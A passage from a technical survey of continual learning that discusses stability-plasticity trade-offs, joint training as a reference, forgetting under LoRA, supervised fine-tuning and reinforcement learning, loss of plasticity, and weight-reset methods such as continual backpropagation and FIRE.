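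The ratio doesn't show whether a gap comes from poor stability or poor plasticity. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) rescales the two separately, measuring plasticity as the accuracy on a newly learned task divided by a reference accuracy for that task, and stability as 1 minus the share of peak accuracy that the model loses by the end.

Joint training is not always the best possible result, however. Lomonaco and Maltoni called it a target and avoided the term "upper bound", because a clever sequential method could in principle beat it. Three recent papers give more specific reasons for caution:

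- **Very different tasks.** *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) found a large and growing advantage for joint training when ten image classes changed gradually over the years. On five unrelated image datasets and ten robot tasks, joint training had no advantage and was sometimes worse.
- **Few examples of new classes.** *Does Prior Data Matter?* (2025) studied sequences that start with 60 well-represented CIFAR-100 classes and then add 40 with only a few images each. Ordinary joint training separated the new classes poorly because the data were so unbalanced, so matching it would be a weak achievement.
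- **Benefits of seeing data together.** *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) proposes that even a model with perfect stability and plasticity would generalise less well than one trained jointly. It reports a benefit from simultaneous training even when all the data come from the same distribution. Part of a gap to joint training may therefore be neither forgetting nor a failure to learn.

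These objections matter least for the benchmarks where researchers would use RAA. Those benchmarks usually split one balanced dataset into tasks, and on them joint training is a much more demanding reference than chance.

### How to read a curve

The following steps use the accuracy table and, where possible, a joint-training run after each task.

1. Check whether the number of possible answers grows. If it stays the same, read average accuracy directly and treat a flat, high curve as good retention.
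2. If it grows, plot the share of the full test set that the model gets right, and add the curve for joint training.
3. If the model's curve levels off at task m, work out the ceiling C_m/C_K and compare the actual level with joint training's final accuracy. A plateau at 40% is a minor problem if joint training reaches 45% and a major one if it reaches 90%.
4. Look at the accuracy on each new task during the plateau. If it is high, the model is losing old knowledge as fast as it gains new knowledge. If it is close to zero, the model has stopped learning.
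5. If the model uses a fixed replay memory, repeat the run with a memory that grows with the number of classes. A plateau that disappears was probably due to the memory.
6. If the curve rises, check whether its ratio to joint training is steady or falling. A falling ratio means that the model is keeping a smaller and smaller share of what the same network could achieve with all the data.

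## Must a model that learns more forget more?

Many of the methods described so far preserved performance on old tasks partly by learning new ones less well. This trade-off may be unavoidable for any continual learner, or it may be specific to the methods researchers have tried.

A trade-off frontier helps to distinguish a better method from a change in settings. Suppose a researcher trains a model many times with different settings and plots accuracy on the new task against accuracy on old ones. The frontier is the set of results that no other result beats on both measures, and it shows the best retention available at each level of new learning. Changing a setting such as EWC's penalty strength λ moves a model along its frontier. A better method shifts the frontier, so that the model retains more of the old tasks at the same accuracy on the new one.

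The single-weight model has a frontier that no method can shift. Its old loss is (w − 1)² and its new loss is (w + 1)². For any w between −1 and 1, the square roots of the two losses add up to 2, so lowering one loss raises the other.

Adding a second weight v that affects only the new task changes that task's loss to (w + v + 1)². Both losses are zero at w = 1 and v = −2. Plain gradient descent from w = 1 and v = 0 doesn't reach that point, because both weights have the same gradient on the new task and decrease equally. It ends at w = 0 and v = −1, where the new loss is 0 and the old loss is 1. EWC reaches zero loss on both tasks for any positive λ, because v doesn't affect the old task and so EWC doesn't penalize changing it. The model can fit both tasks, so the trade-off under plain gradient descent comes from the training method here.

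Joint training gives a rough test of whether a real network has room, and the Split MNIST network passed it.

### Wide networks and deep networks

Even so, a trade-off can appear when the training method stays the same and only the network's shape changes. *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared four versions of ResNet-18, a common image network, of nearly equal size (11.1 to 11.6 million weights). Each version learned 100 classes of ImageNet photographs in ten tasks, using the replay method iCaRL with 2,000 stored images. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that accuracy on an old task never rose above its first value.

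| Network | Learning accuracy | Average forgetting | Implied final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (18 layers, width 64) | 86.4% | 35.8 | 54.2% |
| Shallower and wider (10 layers, width 96) | 83.4% | 33.2 | 53.6% |
| ResNet-18 with more features entering the output layer | 84.6% | 34.2 | 53.9% |
| Deeper and narrower (26 layers, width 52) | 86.7% | 36.0 | 54.3% |

The shallower, wider network learned 3.0 points less and forgot 2.6 points less, so its final accuracy barely changed, as expected from movement along a frontier. The effect is small, though, given that forgetting varied between task orders with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.0 points. The deeper network's differences of 0.3 points are too small to count as evidence.

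The fixed number of weights matters too. When Mirzadeh and colleagues widened their networks and let the number of weights grow, the wider networks forgot less and learned new tasks at least as well as the narrower ones.

As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose Dual-Arch, which pairs a deep, narrow network with a shallow, wide one. For each new task, the deep network trains first, with no term in its loss to protect old tasks. The shallow network then learns from the correct labels and the deep network's output probabilities, while an existing continual learning method protects what it learned from old tasks. Only the shallow network makes the final predictions.

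Adding Dual-Arch to five methods on four benchmarks raised final accuracy in all 20 comparisons, by 0.4 to 10.3 points, and lowered average forgetting in 19. The exception was the WA method on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, where forgetting rose from 19.1 to 24.9 points while final accuracy rose from 46.8% to 55.0%. These figures imply that learning accuracy rose from about 65% to 79%, so the network had more accuracy to lose.

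By the same calculation, learning accuracy fell in 15 of the 20 comparisons, usually by a few points or less. With a method called MEMO on 20 tasks of CIFAR-100, forgetting fell from 35.7 points to 24.1, while implied learning accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 85.3%. This is a far better trade-off than changing the shape of a single network produced, so the frontier seems to have shifted.

The two networks' different shapes explain only part of Dual-Arch's gain. On ten tasks of CIFAR-100, removing the deep network lowered average incremental accuracy by 2.6 points, but replacing it with a second shallow, wide one lowered it by 0.7. Dual-Arch also took 1.4 to 1.8 times as long to train as a single network.

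Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, suggest that width matters mainly because it affects how much the features change. In "lazy" training, features stay close to their initial values, and in "rich" training they change substantially. The researchers varied a single setting to move gradually from one to the other. When a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once, more feature learning always lowered the error. When it trained on the classes in stages, forgetting stayed low up to a point and then rose sharply, and final accuracy was best at about a tenth of the fully rich setting. Extra width reduced forgetting only when it made training lazier. So learning more may add little forgetting over part of the range and much more beyond it.

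### Fine-tuning language models

Further training can damage the abilities a language model gained in pretraining. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. After further pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on tests of its earlier abilities, while LoRA with relatively large matrices scored 0.617. After training on programming instructions, full fine-tuning scored 0.414 and LoRA with smaller matrices scored 0.509. After 16 passes through mathematics instructions, LoRA with large matrices forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning (0.567 against 0.559).

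LoRA also learned less, so this result alone could reflect a different point on the same trade-off between learning and forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) therefore compares models that fit the new task equally well, and LoRA still forgot less. At large learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds an EWC-like penalty to LoRA that discourages the weight changes estimated to do the most harm to earlier abilities. The penalty reduced forgetting by about four percentage points. Strengthening it reduced forgetting further, but the model then learned less or took longer to learn.

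Some changes to LoRA seem to reduce forgetting without reducing learning. *Least but not Last* (2026) varies which components of the pretrained weight matrices LoRA starts from. In one set of results, ordinary LoRA had 93.0% accuracy and 6.6 points of forgetting, while the most accurate variant had 93.7% and 2.2 points. The least accurate variant, at 85.9%, also forgot the most, at 47.7 points, which shows that a method can be bad at both learning and retention. Accuracy differed little among the better variants, so the main gain was in retention.

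### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

A sharp recent dispute about the frontier concerns two ways of training a pretrained model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at equal performance on the new task. They used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of versions of the model with different settings, then tested them on that task and on six unrelated benchmarks of general ability. They kept the versions within two points of the best trade-offs and fitted a curve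 through them.

As models trained with RL improved on the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Models trained with SFT reached similar performance on the new task only by losing earlier abilities, most sharply in mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern. Larger language models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with better general abilities, but SFT on the chemistry questions still made them forget.

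Shenfeld and colleagues explain the gap by how far training moves the model's answers from those of the original. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Suppose a question has two correct answers, to which the original model gives probabilities of 30% and 20%, with the other 50% going to wrong answers. RL can reach perfect accuracy by raising the two in proportion, to 60% and 40%. SFT on examples that always give the second answer would push the probabilities towards 0% and 100%. Both models would always answer correctly, but the KL divergence from the original would be 0.69 for the RL model and 1.61 for the SFT model.

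They tested this account on a small network trained to respond to a handwritten digit by naming any digit that was odd or even to match. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured forgetting as the loss of that ability. KL divergence on the digits predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted it much less well, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

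Two further experiments suggest that RL has no special protection against forgetting. SFT retained more than RL when it used the correct labels closest to the network's original answers. A model trained by SFT on an RL-trained model's answers matched RL's trade-off. An RL variant that learned only from its correct answers also behaved like ordinary RL. Forgetting seems to depend on whether the training answers are ones the model could already have given.

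Other work partly supports this. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used SFT to train a smaller Qwen model and a model from another family, Gemma, on answers from a larger Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model forgot much less than the Gemma model, and it beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that an RL model kept more of its earlier ability than an SFT model despite its larger KL divergence. In that study, SFT and RL caused similar amounts of forgetting while the models had learned little of the new task, and SFT caused more forgetting only later.

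*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same difference. In a model that mixes one old and one new behaviour, SFT on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero, while an RL-style objective preserves the old behaviour. However, the RL-style objective's target already includes the old behaviour, so the comparison favours RL.

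### When RL does forget

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests understated how much models forget under RL. Some tests used datasets older than the model, which it might have seen in pretraining, and others used a narrow range of tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which takes both images and text, on five recent tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts.

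In the table, GRPO and GSPO are standard RL methods, and CPO is their own. Backward transfer is calculated from the other two columns.

| Method | Learning accuracy | Final average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | −28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −13.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% | −8.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −17.7 |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | −3.0 |

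In the table, the original model averaged 59.5% on 11 external benchmarks, compared with 53.1% after GRPO, 50.9% after GSPO and 44.9% after SFT. Both RL methods caused forgetting, but less than SFT did. This is consistent with the main comparison in *RL's Razor*, but it contradicts the idea that RL leaves earlier abilities almost untouched.

In the table, GSPO learned more than GRPO and forgot more, which is a movement along the frontier. CPO learned about as much as GSPO and forgot far less, which is a shift of the frontier. GSPO also learned more and forgot less than SFT, but the table has only one result for each method, and SFT might have done better with other settings.

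The two papers also disagree about where to measure KL divergence. Luo and colleagues prove that the loss of reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,D_{old}}$$

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer, and D_old is the average KL divergence per token, measured on the old task. Divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the tasks are similar. In practice it can still be a good predictor, as *RL's Razor* found, because a model that changes a lot on one kind of input often changes on others.

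In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and attribute RL's advantage to learning from the model's own answers, although Luo and colleagues say the paper partly credits the KL penalty in standard methods. Luo and colleagues' own results for this model suggest that the penalty reduces forgetting, since GRPO lost 8.2 points with it and 13.6 without it. They nevertheless conclude that it does not, and they report no consistent gain in final accuracy across model sizes.

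CPO is closer to EWC than to the KL penalty. It treats the weights that moved most during earlier tasks as important and penalises further changes to them, which requires no old data. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final accuracy of 56.2%, barely better than GSPO.

Forgetting can also occur within a single task. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked individual training questions and found that during RL, the model kept learning to solve new questions while losing the ability to solve some it had solved earlier. In mathematics, the growing losses limited the improvement in overall accuracy. A model may therefore still be learning when its overall score levels off, just as it may be when its RAA curve is flat.

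### When less forgetting goes with better transfer

Retaining old knowledge might also help a model learn new tasks. In *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies missed this because they measured learning after training the model on the new task under restrictions meant to protect old ones. A penalty such as EWC's can lower the score on the new task even if the model's features suit that task well.

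They therefore measured transfer before this training began. After each task, they froze the features and trained a temporary output layer on a few examples per class from the next task. They recorded its test accuracy, discarded it and continued the normal training. If p_k(j) is the accuracy of this probe on task j + 1 with k examples per class, the transfer score is

$$\text{Transfer}_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} p_k(j)$$

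They ranked training runs once by this score and once by how little the model forgot. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was positive on every benchmark, ranging from 0.16 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was strongest on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, and weakest with a pretrained network on CIFAR-100 when every task contained one class from each of the 20 broad categories.

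This is good evidence against a simple rule that retention harms future learning, but it doesn't establish that reducing forgetting improves transfer. When training started from random weights, the two methods that usually forgot least could train on all the old data, which may have improved retention and features independently. With pretrained networks, the method LP-FT transferred better than its forgetting on the benchmark tasks would predict. Chen and colleagues point out that it had kept more of what the network learned in pretraining. It also used a tenth of the other methods' learning rate, so its features may have transferred well because they had changed less.

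How plasticity is measured also matters. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy after full training on a task, while the probe measures how useful existing features are for a task the network hasn't trained on. A network could score well on the probe and still have trouble learning new features. Kim and colleagues measured gains from full training when they found the negative correlation in language-model features.

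The tasks in one of the benchmarks, CLEAR100, conflict little because they contain photographs of the same 100 classes from successive years. When Chen and colleagues started from random weights, even plain fine-tuning improved accuracy on earlier years by an average of 5.1 points. On 100 tasks of different ImageNet classes, it reduced accuracy on earlier tasks by 54.6 points. How much a model forgets as it learns therefore depends partly on how much the tasks have in common, as the dot product of their gradients suggests.

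### Networks that stop learning

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) showed that networks trained on a long series of changing tasks can gradually become worse at learning new ones, even under ordinary training, with no penalty or frozen layer to protect old tasks. Smaller networks deteriorated sooner. Such a network can forget old tasks and also fail to learn new ones, so its poor learning does not improve retention.

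*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* tested whether larger models avoid this loss. The researchers trained eight models, with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting word embeddings), on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of each model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured the area under the copy's error curve, where a larger area meant slower learning.

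The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first cycle. The 83-million-parameter model did so only after the seventh, and the largest first improved by more than 1.5% before it too began to decline. The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline starts:

$$T = 1.3\times 10^{-5}\;P^{0.8269}$$

Here T is the number of language tasks and P the number of parameters. Doubling the model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This prediction extrapolates from eight much smaller models, some of which didn't fit the curve closely.

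Three models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also declined eventually, so the decline does not require switching between languages. The 27-million-parameter model learned Vietnamese more slowly than at its first test after 475 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 320 billion when it trained on the languages in turn.

The cause of the decline remains unclear. Some models developed many units with very low activity. In others, the attention heads, which determine how strongly each word draws on the rest, spread their attention too narrowly or too widely. The average size of the weights often grew. None of these changes matched the decline in every model.

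### Restoring plasticity by resetting weights

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and co-authors proposed, keeps resetting the units that seem least useful. Write h_i for the output of unit i, w_ik for its outgoing weights and β for a number slightly below 1. The usefulness of the unit is a running average:

$$u_i \leftarrow \beta\,u_i + (1-\beta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

The method gives the least useful units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. It then exempts these units from further resets for a while, so they have time to become useful.

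In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*, Jučas (2025) found that networks trained with continual backpropagation forgot significantly more than those trained with any of the four alternatives tested. These included ordinary training and Shrink and Perturb, which slightly shrinks all the weights and adds noise. The gap was largest in long task sequences and when old tasks returned periodically.

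A possible reason is that the formula measures usefulness on current data, so a unit that responds only to an old task looks useless while the network trains on a new one. With β = 0.99, the measured usefulness of an inactive unit falls below 1% of its starting value within 500 steps.

The original method probably did not achieve the best possible trade-off between plasticity and forgetting. Jučas also tried adding noise to the selected units instead of erasing them, resetting units only in the first hidden layer, and resetting only some of each unit's weights. All three changes reduced forgetting, with only a small loss of plasticity.

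Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for a reset that changes the weights as little as possible. They measure plasticity by how close a weight matrix W is to one that preserves the length of its inputs. Such a matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, and they prove that matrices close to this condition have fewer nearly inactive units and a smoother loss. They measure stability by the squared distance between the old and new weights. The matrix that meets the condition at the smallest distance is

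$$\widetilde{W} = W\,(W^{\top}W)^{-1/2}$$

For example, if a matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and shrinks another to a tenth of its length, the new matrix keeps both directions but no longer stretches or shrinks either. FIRE approximates this solution with a few matrix multiplications each time new data arrive, which adds less than 1% to training time.

In tests on images, text and reinforcement learning, models reset with FIRE usually learned better than models trained ordinarily or reset in other ways, and their accuracy hardly dropped after the reset. After long pretraining on Wikipedia text, a language model with about 100 million parameters had become worse at learning from a broader collection of text, but it learned well after a FIRE reset. Resetting all its weights was worse than not resetting it at all, because that also discarded useful knowledge.

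However, Han and colleagues let the networks keep training on old data, so the results show that a reset can restore plasticity without discarding useful features, but not that a network would retain old tasks without their data. Distance between weights may also be an unreliable sign of retention, since the weight-based measures in *RL's Razor* predicted forgetting poorly.

### Which scores reveal a loss of plasticity?

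The standard scores can fail to reveal this problem even when it is severe. Suppose three learners each learn five equally difficult tasks with the same number of possible answers, and each loses 10 percentage points on every old task by the end. The first reaches 90% on every new task, the second starts at 90% but does worse on later ones, and the third reaches 70% on every new task.

| Accuracy on each new task | Learning accuracy | Average forgetting | Final average accuracy |
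|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90% | 10 | 82% |
| 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70% | 10 | 62% |
| 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70% | 10 | 62% |

Average forgetting is the same for all three learners. Learning accuracy and average accuracy show that something is wrong with the second learner, but they don't distinguish it from the third, which learns no worse at the end than at the start. Only the accuracies on new tasks, read in the order the tasks were learned, show the second learner's decline.

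Real tasks are rarely equally difficult, and in class-incremental tests the number of possible answers grows, so accuracy that falls from one task to the next could reflect harder tests. Training a new network on each task with the same budget gives a baseline for that task's difficulty. Intransigence has a similar purpose, but its reference model also trains on the data from all earlier tasks, so a gap could also arise because the continual learner has less of that data.

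The Vietnamese test avoids the problem by using the same new task every time. However, training on other languages can help with Vietnamese while the network's ability to learn declines, and the score combines both effects. That is probably why the larger models improved first. The few-shot probe used by Chen and colleagues is less suitable because it trains only an output layer, so it can't detect whether the rest of the network has become hard to train.

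### Comparisons that would settle the question

To show that one method has a better frontier than another, researchers need to run both with many settings and compare retention at the same level of new learning. If one method reaches 80% on new tasks and 60% on old ones, and another reaches 70% on both, these results don't show which has the better frontier. *RL's Razor* made this kind of comparison for single new tasks. Repeating it on the five tasks of *RL Forgets!* would show whether SFT's disadvantage persists over a sequence when researchers also vary SFT's settings.

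The methods should also have the same access to old data, the same number of weights and the same training time. Otherwise, a gain may come from extra resources, as could partly be true in the experiments by Chen and colleagues and with Dual-Arch. A joint-training run with the same network would then show how much room for improvement remains. If no sequential method comes close to joint training under equal conditions, the trade-off comes from learning in sequence. If joint training also has to sacrifice some tasks for others, the network is probably too small.

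Researchers need a different experiment to tell whether a network learns new tasks poorly because it is protecting old ones or because it has lost plasticity. They could train two identical networks on the same long sequence, one with protection for old tasks and one without, and regularly compare how well a copy of each learns an unseen task with how well a new network learns it. If both fall behind the new network equally, protection isn't the cause. If only the protected network falls behind, protection is impairing its learning. Repeating the test with continual backpropagation or FIRE, without access to old data, would then show whether resetting weights can reduce that impairment.
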